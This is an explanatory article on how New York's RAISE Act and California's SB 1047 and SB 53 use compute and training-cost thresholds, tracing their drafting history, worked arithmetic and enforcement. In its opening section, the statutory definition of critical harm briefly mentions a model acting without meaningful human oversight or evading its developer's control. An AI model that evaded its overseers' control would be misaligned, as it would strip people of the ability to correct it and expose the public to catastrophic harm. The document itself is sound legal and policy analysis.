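# Compute and training-cost thresholds in New York's RAISE Act and other US state bills

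## What do these laws measure, and where does New York's law stand now?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a New York State law regulating developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. From 1 January 2027, it requires them to publish basic information about each new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The biggest developers must also publish and follow a written framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the act's current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), this is the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without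 meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

California has had a similar law, SB 53, since January 2026. Illinois has another, SB 315, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

Each of these laws imposes duties on any company that meets its numerical tests. All three test how much computation went into training a model, with the threshold at 10^26 operations (the compute line). There is also a test in dollars. In New York, the version that the legislature passed in 2025 used the cost of that computation, and a 2026 amendment replaced it with the company's revenue.

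### Operations and training compute

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Each multiplication or addition is one operation. The statutory term "integer or floating-point operations" covers arithmetic on whole numbers and on numbers with a fractional part, and both count equally.

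Training is the process that sets the weights. The computer predicts the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real next fragment, nudges the weights so that the error shrinks, and repeats this over trillions of fragments, or tokens. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

The six has a simple origin. Making the prediction takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which puts it just over the compute line. (Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, and then only those count in the formula.)

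The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. At 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic sustained rate for a data-centre chip of the mid-2020s, one chip would need nearly 8,000 years to perform that many operations. A cluster of 25,000 such chips would need a little under four months.

Running a finished model takes far less computing per use than training it, because the computer only makes predictions and does not adjust the weights. At two operations per weight per token, the trillion-weight model spends about 10^15 operations on a 500-token answer, so it would have to write about 100 billion answers to use as much arithmetic as its training did. A popular model may well write that many, but this would not change its legal status, because the definitions count only the computing used in training.

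### The stages of training

"Training" covers several stages, and the total depends on which of them count. Developers begin with experiments, including small models that test a mix of data or a setting and sometimes large runs that fail and are discarded. The final training run then produces the finished model. After the main run on a broad mass of text, developers usually train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to common questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning involves running the model a great deal, but this is part of training because its purpose is to change the weights.

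The two versions of New York's law treat the stages of training differently. The 2025 text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted only the cost of compute for the "final training run". It did not define that phrase, so it was unclear whether later fine-tuning was included. The current definition counts only operations, and it includes those used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage reaches it alone. The definition does not mention preliminary experiments or abandoned runs.

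On the natural reading of the current text, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model is not a "frontier developer". The text defines that as a person who has used, or intends to use, computing power above the threshold to train the model. The company has used only a small amount itself, even though the model's total training took more than 10^26 operations.

Knowledge distillation can produce a capable model without most of that arithmetic. For example, a developer could have a large model that is good at school algebra, the teacher, write out worked solutions to a million problems, and then train a much smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. Because the student learns from clean demonstrations instead of the algebra found on the internet, it can end up nearly as good at algebra with a small fraction of the teacher's weights and operations. This leaves a gap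 in a law that counts operations, because a student can come close to its teacher's ability with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act had a clause to cover such students, but the 2026 version does not.

### Triggers on models and on companies

These laws need a trigger, a fact that determines when their duties apply. Safety frameworks, tests and incident reports take staff and money, and a law that required them for everything it defined as artificial intelligence would cover spam filters and student projects. Companies also need to know in advance whether they are covered. The number of computing operations used in training meets that need, because a developer can calculate it beforehand from the planned size of the model and its data. A model's danger would be the most natural trigger, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and experts may disagree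 about the results once it does. New York's current definition relies on advance calculation, since it covers a person who has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to use enough computing power, even before training is complete.

The number of operations used to train a model, and the cost of those operations, are fixed once training ends. A company's revenue and total spending can change from year to year, so a developer whose revenue grows from $450 million this year to $550 million next year would cross New York's revenue threshold without changing its models.

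Both versions of the RAISE Act combine the two kinds of trigger. Under the 2025 text, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost (or be distilled from one that did), and the company had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Under the current text, only the operations threshold applies to the model. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold is a frontier developer and must publish a short transparency report and report incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers are subject to the requirements for a safety framework, registration and regular summaries of internal risk assessments.

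Under the amended act, a start-up with $50 million of revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has the lighter duties. If it had spent over $100 million on the final training run, it would have had the full set under the 2025 text, regardless of its revenue. A bank with $50 billion of revenue and no model near the compute threshold has no duties under either text. The start-up also faces none of the amended act's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, because they apply only to failures by large frontier developers.

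Developers, not the state, determine whether they meet the thresholds. The National Law Review advises them to keep a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their links to New York.

### How New York made the law, and then remade it

New York calls each numbered version of a bill a print. When a committee amends a bill and orders it reprinted, the number gains a letter. The Senate bill, S6953, became S6953-A on 3 June 2025 and S6953-B on 9 June, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, a page from a bill-tracking service. Prints of the same bill can differ in substance. For example, the B print set a $5 million minimum cost for distilled models, while the original print set none.

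Both houses must pass the same text, so on 12 June the Assembly set aside its companion bill, A6453, and passed the Senate's B print. The Senate had approved that print the same day by 58 votes to 1.

The way bills reach the governor is peculiar to New York. The state constitution gives the governor ten days, excluding Sundays, to decide on a bill, or thirty if the legislature is out of session. But it sets no date by which the legislature must send the bill over, as MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, explained in June 2025. If the Senate passed the bill first, its sponsor can have it held, and by long custom it is held until the governor asks for it. A ban on non-compete agreements passed in June 2023, and the governor called for it and vetoed it on 22 December. The RAISE Act reached Governor Kathy Hochul on 9 December 2025, almost six months after it passed, and she signed it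 ten days later.

The governor and legislature use those months to negotiate changes, which they usually make through a chapter amendment. A signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws (the RAISE Act is chapter 699 of 2025). If the governor wants changes, she agrees on them with the sponsor and the legislative leaders and signs the original bill unchanged. The legislature then passes a second bill that amends the new chapter. No rule requires it to do so, though MultiState knew of no case where it had reneged. Hochul has used chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven.

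The governor approved the first bill on the condition that the agreed changes be passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The second bill, S8828, is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It repeals the whole article that the first bill created and replaces it with a new one under the same name and number, 44-B.

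As a result, some summaries of the law contain errors. PRIA's overview still gives maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, which come from the repealed text. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the computing threshold as an addition made by the amendment, although the 2025 text already had it.

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act was to take effect ninety days after signature, so Counsel Stack's *Scope* (2026) lists it as effective on 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment that moved the date to 2027 on 27 March. The 2025 version therefore seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

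The article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki dates the bill's introduction to 5 March 2025. The Senate bill is dated 27 March, so the earlier date is presumably that of the Assembly version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Introduction in the legislature |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass the B print |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs it |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment |
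| 1 January 2027 | The amended act takes effect |

### The position in late 2026

A new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), administers the law. Its first full-time hire was reported only in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). On 10 November the state opened a portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. Infobae reported that a spokeswoman would not say how the state would deal with companies that fail to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), however, DIGIT may charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, after notice and a hearing. The same section requires registered companies to pay the office's running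 costs and the office to publish a list of those companies. The Attorney General, Letitia James, enforces the act's other duties. On 17 November she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead that work, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Ten days later the unit was still looking for attorneys, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

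## Why did legislators add a dollar test to the compute line?

The compute line began as a federal threshold with no dollar test. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, imposed reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also uses only a compute threshold, set ten times lower at 10^25 operations.

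The dollar figure came from California. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from very large models. Developers of a "covered model" would have had to check whether it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, take precautions if it could, and keep the ability to shut it down. The bill set its size threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as the executive order. The Legislature amended the bill ten times before sending it to the governor, changing the definition of a covered model more than once.

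### How the price entered SB 1047

Until June 2024, the bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if it used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect the model to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The second test accounted for improvements in training methods. If engineers in 2027 could get the same results from 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill would still have covered their model.

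Before $100 million became part of the legal test, Wiener's side used the figure only to describe the cost of training a model at the compute threshold. A release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener put that cost at over $100 million. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, repeated the figure on 20 May and gave the actual test in brackets after it. At that point, the bill would still have covered a model that passed the compute line for $40 million. In the same letter, he acknowledged complaints that the wording could burden small developers and academic researchers and promised to look at changes. He announced the main change at a town hall, as reported in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. A covered model would now need both 10^26 operations and a training cost of at least $100 million.

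The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was the first to include the dollar condition. It removed the performance route, based the cost on average market prices for cloud computing, and raised the $100 million threshold each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index. Later that month, an Assembly committee changed the pricing date from "at the time of training" to the start of training, so a developer could settle the figure before beginning a run that might last months. The RAISE Act's definition of compute cost follows this formula closely.

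Fine-tuning needed its own rule because a company can take someone else's covered model and train it further. Under the June 5 text, that company took over responsibility once it had used more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's amendments, described in its *SB 1047* (2024), replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are close for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, 25 percent would be 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed figure.

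The committee's analysts doubted that the new figure was right. They cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. They also cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training. If those figures are right, a company could change a model's behaviour while staying far below 3 × 10^25 operations, and the original developer would remain responsible for the result.

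The fine-tuning rule had no price condition until August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and opposed the bill, pointed this out to Wiener on 2 August. Amendments of 15 August then added a minimum cost of $10 million. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as further protection for open-source development, where people routinely fine-tune models that others have released. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost $30 million, so the minimum would have excluded no one until prices fell by two-thirds.

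| Text of SB 1047 | New model | Fine-tuned version of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | No separate threshold |
| 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Responsibility shifts above 25% of the original's operations |
| Committee text, 18 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
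| Final bill, 3 September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

### The sponsors' reasons

Wiener repeatedly gave the same reason for the amendment, which was to keep start-ups out. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) was addressed to two of the bill's main critics, Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In it, Wiener wrote on 1 July that his wish not to cover start-ups by accident had led to several amendments, including the $100 million requirement. The bill, he wrote, now reached "only large labs, not startups". In May he had also mentioned academics, promising clarity that the bill placed no new requirements on anyone not spending massive resources to train a frontier model from scratch.

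A second reason was concern about future models. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations, and that the performance route would eventually cover smaller models with similar general ability. MultiState presents the cost condition and the removal of the performance route as Wiener's response to both concerns. Consistent with that account, Wiener said in July that the cost condition would make sure the bill "remains focused" on the largest and most powerful models.

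A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as hardware improves. Andreessen Horowitz gave an example while arguing against the bill. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" to certain countries based on their speed, and the firm observed that the same limits would apply to today's smartphones. A fixed dollar threshold becomes outdated much more slowly, which is an argument for adding one.

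The dollar figure also limited the regulator's power. Under the June text, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the number of operations from 2027, both for new models and for fine-tuned ones. It could not change the $100 million figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that only future legislation could do that. The office could therefore lower the compute line to any level without covering a new model that cost $60 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the office had unchecked discretion to draw in start-ups. The company overlooked the dollar limit for new models, but its complaint was fair for fine-tuned models until the August amendment.

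Companies may also have wanted a figure they could budget against. This is an inference from the text, under which a developer can look up cloud prices on the day training starts. Wiener came closest to saying this when he called the two thresholds "very clear", but he was answering Y Combinator's claim that courts might apply the bill to ordinary software. In his letters, he based his argument on who could afford such training.

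New York's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, said less about their reasons for the dollar test. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) said that the RAISE Act "only applies to the largest AI companies", meaning those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. He presented the act as targeted and unlikely to stifle innovation. Bores's memo on the original bill, as summarised in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), lists four things that AI companies should do, none of which concerns the dollar figure: have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents.

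An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm commentary, described the RAISE Act's narrow scope as an answer to key criticisms of SB 1047 and credited the high cost threshold with protecting start-ups. The point about start-ups matches what Gounardes wrote. But the cost test cannot have answered criticisms of SB 1047, because New York took the $100 million figure from that bill, which had included it for its last three months. New York also did not need the cost test to spare universities, since the act separately exempted accredited colleges engaged in academic research.

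### "And" versus "or"

The effect of the cost test depends on whether a bill joins it to the compute threshold with "and" or "or". A model can be above or below each threshold, which gives four cases.

| | Compute cost above $100 million | Compute cost of $100 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| **More than 10^26 operations** | Covered with "and"; covered with "or" | Covered with "or" only |
| **10^26 operations or fewer** | Covered with "or" only | Not covered |

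SB 1047 (June 2024) and the RAISE Act (2025) both joined the cost test to the compute test with "and". This can only narrow the law, because it excludes models that meet the compute test but not the cost test. Using "or" could only have widened the law, by adding models that meet the cost test alone.

At any one price for computing, at most one of the two mixed cells can contain models. The limits coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar, because 10^26 operations then cost $100 million. If the price is two dollars, a model with 6 × 10^25 operations costs $120 million and sits in the bottom-left cell. The top-right cell is empty, because every model above the compute line costs more than $200 million. If the price is 50 cents, a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations costs $75 million and sits in the top-right cell. The bottom-left cell is then empty, because a model needs at least 2 × 10^26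 operations to cost $100 million.

When "and" joins the two tests, the cost test has no effect while the price stays above a dollar. Below a dollar, the cost test sets the threshold, and the number of operations needed for coverage rises as computing gets cheaper, to 2 × 10^26 at 50 cents and 10^27 at ten cents. The formula uses average market prices, so what a company actually pays doesn't affect whether it is covered.

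If Wiener was right in May 2024 that training above the compute line already cost more than $100 million, the cost test in the June amendment excluded no models when he announced it. It would protect only future start-ups that reached 10^26 operations after prices had dropped, so Wiener's two reasons are much the same.

Removing the performance route was the larger change. That route would have covered more models every year as training methods improved, whereas the cost test would cover fewer as computing got cheaper. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the switch from "or" to "and" a big change that "severely weakens" the bill. MultiState reported a similar complaint from supporters of regulation, who thought it watered down both the bill's intent and its longevity. Indexing the cost threshold to inflation would also reduce the number of models covered. With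 inflation of 3 percent a year, the $100 million threshold would rise to about $116 million after five years, even as the price of each operation fell.

The Assembly committee recognized the difficulty but left it for later lawmakers to resolve. Its analysts wrote that the legislature might have to change the figure if training with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of critical harm. Such a change could be difficult, since the legislature had just spent months arguing over this definition.

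There is a case for letting the law narrow in this way. Pistillo and colleagues observe that computing has become cheaper but developers' use of it has grown even faster, so the cost of training has risen dramatically. While that trend lasts, the leading models will cost more than $100 million to train even as the cost of reaching older levels of capability falls below that amount, so the cost test keeps the law on the newest and largest models. A legislator worried about unknown abilities at the frontier would accept this, but it poorly serves one worried about a known ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, because that ability is no less dangerous when it costs less to produce.

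### Objections to counting money

The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) argues that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state, and that the Frontier Model Division would search companies' finances for models that should have been declared. It also argues that SB 1047's cost test is unfair between competitors, because a company that trained a model above the threshold would be regulated permanently, while a rival training six months later could do so for less.

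The complaint about measurement is weaker than it looks, because the bill based the cost on market prices rather than the company's actual spending. A developer needed only its count of operations and an average price, although "average" is open to interpretation. Legislators needed a cost figure anyway, because the bill's June text capped civil penalties at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model costing $100 million, those caps are $10 million and $30 million, the same as the maximum fines in the RAISE Act as passed.

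The point about rivals is harder to answer. Two companies could train equally large models half a year apart, and only the company that trained first would have duties. The bill made this worse by fixing the price at the start of training, so the earlier model would stay covered however cheap computing became. But a test that used current prices would let models drop out of the law while people were still using them.

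Andreessen Horowitz criticized the test from the opposite side, calling the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" as a protection for start-ups. It wrote that even early-stage AI companies routinely had training costs above that level, and that many, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Money raised is not the same as the compute cost of one model, since it can also pay for staff, data and several smaller models, and a company would still have had to use more than 10^26 operations to be covered. But the firm had found a real flaw in Wiener's description, which treated the test as a measure of a company's size when it measured the cost of a model. A young company with no revenue could still exceed the $100 million threshold if it had enough money from investors.

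The firm's numerical evidence is weaker. The firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, GPT-4), up from none sixteen months earlier, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. Those figures are for each model's entire training, but the 3 × 10^25 rule concerned only the operations spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Wiener said in July that no publicly released model had reached 10^26.

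The most basic objection to a dollar test is that cost measures resources, not danger. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed the bill, that it intentionally focused on models costing over $100 million because they had "the greatest potential for both benefit and harm". In July he had cited testing as evidence for the threshold, arguing that developers had tested the models then on the market for highly hazardous capabilities and that a threshold above those models exempted ones known to be safe.

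That reasoning supports a line based on operations but gives little support to one based on price. Two models trained by the same method on the same data with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have the same abilities, even if one was trained when 10^18 operations cost a dollar and the other when they cost 50 cents. But the first would cost $150 million and the second $75 million, so only the first would be covered. The cost test therefore adds nothing to the count of operations as a measure of harm, though it can be defended as a way of placing duties on those who can afford them, which is how Wiener usually defended it.

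### The veto, and what New York kept

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 at the end of August 2024, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he objected to the trigger, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether people deployed a system in a high-risk setting, let it make critical decisions or gave it sensitive data.

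The amendments had left the bill more exposed to this criticism. Wiener had narrowed it to the most expensive models to satisfy people who thought it reached too far, and the governor then vetoed it partly because it covered only those models. The performance test removed in June would have partly met the objection, because it covered models that matched the large ones with less computing. But a small model that was dangerous in one specialised field could still have scored poorly on general benchmarks and escaped coverage. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

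A related criticism was that the bill relied on a rigid threshold. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports the worry that without a way to bring in other measures, the law would become obsolete, capturing routine models and missing small, efficient ones. The bill let the state update the number of operations from 2027, but gave it no way to replace operations and dollars with another kind of test.

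When Bores and Gounardes brought their bill forward in 2025, they reduced the duties in SB 1047 but largely kept its thresholds. They dropped the shutdown requirement, as the article on Mondaq noted, and the new liability for developers whose models caused critical harm. They kept the compute line, the $100 million test and the cloud-price formula, along with duties such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The act as passed set its compute line at more than 10^26 operations, although Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that New York had avoided thresholds based on operations.

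Two of New York's changes affected who was covered. The state added a condition on the company's total spending, and it replaced the fine-tuning rule with the distillation clause, which reached some of the smaller models that Newsom had worried about. New York's legislature passed the pairing of compute and cost tests that Wiener had invented, but a month later, in July 2025, he proposed a new version of SB 53, his next bill on the subject, which used 10^26 operations with no cost test.

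## How did the RAISE Act's tests work, and how did they change before passage?

The B print, the text that became law in December 2025, used three linked definitions to determine whom it covered. "Compute cost" defined the cost of training a model, "frontier model" combined that cost with a compute threshold, and "large developer" identified the company responsible. Only large developers had duties. Before deploying a frontier model, they had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, keep records of their tests and put safeguards in place against critical harm. Critical harm meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

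### Compute cost

The B print, as published by the New York State Senate, defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". It required developers to calculate this cost using the average published market prices of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training".

As in SB 1047, compute cost is based on average published prices for renting chip time, not on what the developer actually spent. If a company spends $60 million running its own chips for the final run, but renting the same chip time at those prices would have cost $110 million, its compute cost is $110 million. Salaries and data do not count because they are not compute.

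Cloud providers sell time on chips, so a developer would multiply chip-hours by an hourly price. For example, a final run of 50 million chip-hours has a compute cost of $105 million at $2.10 an hour and $95 million at $1.90, so a 20-cent difference decides whether the model meets the cost test. Providers publish different prices for different chips, regions and contract lengths, and the act did not specify which prices to average or how to weight them.

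The developer made that choice, but it had to be reasonable. The attorney general could sue a company that had wrongly treated itself as exempt, but she would probably have had to show that its estimate was unreasonable, which would be difficult if two sensible averages fell on either side of $100 million. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a June 2025 close reading of the bill, called this definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". The definition was generous, and it was clear for a model costing $300 million, but it was much less clear for one near the threshold, such as a model costing $101 million.

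The pricing date was a smaller problem. The B print counted only the final run but used prices from when the company started training "such model", which might have been in an earlier run. If prices fell by 10 percent between that start and the final run, using the earlier prices would make the cost about 11 percent higher.

### Frontier models and large developers

Paragraph (a) of the frontier model definition paired a test of 10^26 operations with a test of $100 million in compute cost. Paragraph (b) added models distilled from a paragraph (a) model if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Only the definition of cost was limited to the final training run, so some training could count towards the operations test but not the cost test.

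Only the legislature could change either number, because New York adopted neither of SB 1047's mechanisms for updating them. Inflation would slowly have widened the New York test, even as cheaper computing narrowed it. At 3 percent inflation, $100 million in five years would be worth about $86 million in today's money.

A large developer was a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models. This looks like a second hurdle, but for anyone who had trained a paragraph (a) model it was no hurdle at all:

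compute cost of one paragraph (a) model > $100 million

total compute cost of the developer's frontier models ≥ compute cost of that one model

so the total > $100 million

Both definitions used the same measure of cost, so a company that trained a single paragraph (a) model was a large developer. The combined cost of a company's frontier models mattered only if all of them were distilled. For example, a company that trained three distilled models at $8 million each would have spent $24 million, too little to be a large developer.

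The act defined "person" to include individuals, companies and any "group of persons acting in concert", but not government bodies. Two firms that jointly trained a model could therefore count as one person. The act applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, wherever the developer had its offices.

The definition of "deploy" begins with the words "to use a frontier model", then excludes training, developing and evaluating models, and complying with the law. On that wording, a company that used a new frontier model only internally, to write its own software, would still have needed a safety protocol first. Mowshowitz read the term more narrowly, as giving outsiders access to a model.

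### Universities and buyers

Accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. A university that trained a $150 million model for research would have had no duties, but the exemption would not have covered running a commercial chatbot. A company's research laboratory was not exempt, even if it worked with a university.

Under a separate rule, a buyer became the large developer if the seller transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself. The buyer then took on the act's duties, even if it had never trained a model. Without this rule, a firm that didn't meet the definition of a large developer could have bought a frontier model without taking on any duties.

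The rule covered only complete transfers. A customer with a broad licence did not become a large developer if the seller kept any rights. A developer that published its weights would normally keep its own rights, so it would remain responsible. Buying all the shares in an AI company would not trigger the rule, because the company would still own the model and remain the large developer. The act also did not cover companies that only built products on someone else's model. According to the National Law Review, it did not hold companies liable for adding a layer on top of a frontier model.

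If a university trained a model for research and then sold it outright to a company, the buyer would appear to become a large developer under the sales rule, even though the university was never one. That reading makes sense because the buyer would not be doing academic research, but it is less certain because the rule did not specifically address exempt sellers.

### Four cases

The following cases assume that none of the models is distilled from another and that each has some connection with New York.

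| Case | More than 10^26 operations? | More than $100 million? | Result under the B print |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $150 million | Yes | Yes | The model is a frontier model and the company is a large developer |
| A company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $90 million | Yes | No | No duties |
| A company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations at $130 million | No | Yes | No duties |
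| A firm buys all rights in the first model | Yes | Yes | The buyer becomes the large developer |

The first two companies both pay 75 cents for every 10^18 operations. At that price, a model must use more than 1.33 × 10^26 operations to cost over $100 million, and the second model uses fewer. The second company could train three such models for a total of $270 million and still have no duties, because none of the three would be a frontier model and so none of that money would count towards its total.

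The third company pays about $1.63 per 10^18 operations, perhaps because it uses its chips inefficiently. It spends $40 million more than the second company but gets only two-thirds as many operations. It meets the cost condition but not the compute condition, and the act required both, so it too has no duties.

In the fourth case, the price the buyer pays does not matter. A bank that bought the $150 million model and all rights to it for $20 million would need a safety protocol before using it. If the bank only licensed the model, the company that trained it would remain the large developer and the bank would have no duties.

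### The three prints compared

The original print, also published by the New York State Senate, already set the two main thresholds at 10^26 operations and $100 million, and neither changed before passage. Bores, the Assembly sponsor, may have stayed close to California's figures for a practical reason. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview recorded before the amendments, he said technology companies had supported an earlier bill on employees' inventions, which he had copied exactly from California, because they dislike having different rules in different states. He was not talking about the RAISE Act's thresholds, but the same reasoning would apply to them.

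The sponsors changed how the bill measured cost and what followed from it. Some of these changes appeared in the New York State Senate's A print, and the rest appeared in the B print.

| | Original print, March 2025 | A print, 3 June | B print, 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, paragraph (a) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same | Same |
| Computing included in the cost | Compute used in training the model | Same | Final training run only |
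| Prices used | Average market prices | Average published market prices | Same as A print |
| Developer's total spending on frontier models | More than $100 million | Same | Same |
| Role of the $5 million figure | Large developer must have trained a frontier model costing more than this | Same | Distilled model must cost more than this |
| Report of total compute cost | Every year, to the attorney general | None | None |
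| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 5% of total compute cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | 15% of total compute cost | $30 million | $30 million |
| Independent audit | Every year | Every year | None |
| Duty before a first qualifying training run | Write and publish a safety protocol | Write a protocol and send it to the state | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | None |

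The Assembly amended its companion bill a little earlier than the Senate. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, places the first amendment before the bill's referral to the Codes Committee. PRIA dates that referral to 29 May, so the Assembly's A print must have existed by then.

Adding the word "published" made the cost easier to check, because the developer, its rivals and the attorney general can all see published prices. An average of all market prices would in principle include prices in private contracts between cloud companies and their largest customers, which outsiders cannot see.

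The requirement that a developer have trained a model costing more than $5 million originally mattered only for distilled models, because a paragraph (a) model cost more than $100 million by definition. The B print moved the $5 million figure into the definition of distilled models.

That move has confused later readers. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original law as covering developers that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. This was the rule in the first two prints, but not in the one the governor signed. The mistake makes little difference to which companies the law covered, but it matters more for which models, because Cooley also describes every model distilled from a frontier model as covered, whatever it cost to train. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation*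 (2025) gives the dollar thresholds but omits the compute threshold. Under that description, the law would have covered the third company above, with its $130 million model.

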